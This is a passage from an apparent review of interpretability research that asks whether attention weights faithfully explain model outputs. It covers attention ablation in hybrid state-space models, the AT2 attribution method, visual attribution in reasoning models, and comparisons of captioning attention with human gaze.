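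Without attention, Jamba lost an average of 6.6 points on GLUE, which includes sentiment classification and entailment, but about 42 points on MMLU. Another version kept only the five heads, out of 32, with the most concentrated weights in each attention layer. It found the needle almost perfectly and lost only about 6 points on MMLU. The paper also says that this version preserved 84% of MMLU performance, which is inconsistent with a 6-point loss because the original model scored at least 42. On GLUE, this version did slightly worse than the one with no attention, which suggests that a few remaining heads can pass misleading information to the layers above them.

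The GLUE result resembles the earlier finding that encoders without self-attention do well on many tasks. But most GLUE tasks have only two or three labels, so a small drop in score may mean only that the intact model wasn't far above chance. The average also combines sentiment tasks with sentence-pair tasks. Replacing self-attention in encoders affected these two kinds of task very differently, and the average can't show whether the same is true in a hybrid.

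Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the state-space layers contribute nothing to it. Their experiment shows that these trained hybrids use attention to retrieve, but not that state-space layers are unable to, because nobody retrained the models without attention, and switching off a head also changes the input to later state-space layers. In the intact model, state-space layers might still contribute to retrieval, for instance by gathering the content that an attention head then picks out. The needle test was also narrow, with the same sentence about San Francisco in all 100 prompts.

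They then changed RecurrentGemma-2B's attention weights while it generated its answer, but not while it processed the prompt. The score gives partial credit for answers that contain only part of the needle.

| Weights while the model writes | Needle score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Weight on the needle removed | 3.7% |
| Weight kept only on the needle | 85.7% |
| Weight only on the needle, spread equally over its tokens | 3.7% |

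The second and third rows are good evidence that attention points to the sentence that matters. Removing that sentence's weight ruins the answer, while removing the weight on everything else improves it, probably because it removes distractions.

The last row shows that attending to the right sentence isn't enough. Equal weights give the model the same mixture of the needle's words at every step, as uniform attention does in a translation model, so it can't identify which word comes next. Michalak and Abreu noticed that the largest weight at the start of the answer was on exactly the token the model had to write. They suspect that this peak moves along the needle, and acknowledge that if it does, equalising the weights was an inadequate test of whether their precise values matter. Copying may depend only on the position of the peak at each step.

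### Can attention predict the effect of removing text?

Retrieval heads account for word-for-word copying, but tracing where an answer came from usually requires more. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested whether attention weights predict how much each part of a prompt influences a response. They divided the prompt into sources, either sentences or single tokens, then repeatedly removed a random half of them and measured how probable the model's original response still was.

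They removed a source by blocking attention to its tokens in every layer and head. Unlike erasing one position in a recurrent classifier, this removes the source completely and doesn't shift the remaining words.

Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. With $a_{\ell h}(s)$ for the weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response, the influence of the source is

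$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ come from 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response needs no removals and takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

The evaluation compared AT2 with a plain average of all heads, with gradients, and with a linear model fitted separately to each response using 32 to 256 removals. One measure was how far the response's log-probability fell when the five highest-scoring sources were removed. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the tasks were news summarization (CNN/DailyMail) and three kinds of question answering (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO). For a DeepSeek reasoning model, the sources included the reasoning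 the model wrote before its answer.

AT2 consistently did better than gradients and the plain average, and about as well as fitting a separate model with many removals. The plain average did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. To see how this can happen, suppose nine heads give passage A a weight of 0.2 and passage B a weight of 0.05, but the model's answer depends only on a tenth head, which gives 0.9 to B and nothing to A. The averages are 0.18 for A and 0.135 for B, so a heatmap of the averages ranks the wrong passage first. AT2 would rank B first if it gave the tenth head a high coefficient and the others low ones.

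Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the specific task. This suggests that, among these tasks, which heads are informative depends more on the model than on the task. All the summarisation and question-answering tasks involve reading a text in the prompt, and none is sentiment or topic classification, so the results can't be compared directly with those for the classifiers of 2019. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present their results by dataset in charts rather than tables, which makes it hard to compare precisely how faithful attention is in summarisation and question answering.

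A good AT2 score is evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict influence, once training on actual removals has identified which heads to trust. It doesn't show that any single head's heatmap is faithful. Adding up separate scores also can't represent redundant evidence. If two sentences state the same fact, the answer may change only when both are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention probably reflects evidence for both words, although the response contains only one.

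The scores were still useful for selecting passages on HotpotQA, where two passages contain the answer and most of the others are distractions. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages and having the model answer again improved its answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by 32 removals.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. The method averages each head's weights over a region of the image and a stretch of the model's reasoning. It then uses these averages, 1,152 of them for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, to predict the effect of blocking that region. The training examples include only responses with correct final answers, so the predictions may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones a user most wants to trace.

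### Resemblance to human gaze

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) compared LSTM and transformer decoders more directly than most text studies have in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They trained four captioning models on the same data, pairing each decoder with either a convolutional or a transformer image encoder. They compared the models' attention weights on 200 images with the eye movements of 49 people. The two tasks were to describe the image and to say what a person in it was paying attention to.

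| Encoder and decoder | Similarity to gaze, person's attention | Similarity to gaze, description | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 88.8% | 89.0% | 0.745 |
| Transformer, LSTM | 81.3% | 82.5% | 0.767 |
| Convolutional, transformer | 73.8% | 60.3% | 0.344 |
| Transformer, transformer | 56.6% | 46.8% | 0.349 |

The percentages are relative to the correlation between one person's gaze and another's, which was only about 0.25 to 0.27. The LSTM decoders matched human gaze more closely than the transformer decoders in every comparison, even though the comparisons used whichever of each transformer decoder's 32 heads matched people best.

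This comparison measures likeness to human gaze, not faithfulness, because it doesn't test whether blocking the heavily weighted regions changes the captions. The last column gives another reason for caution. People's gaze maps for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.658, so the LSTM maps changed less with the task than human gaze did, while the transformer maps changed much more. A map can match gaze by favouring the parts of an image that people look at in any task, and still reveal little about why the model wrote one caption rather than another.
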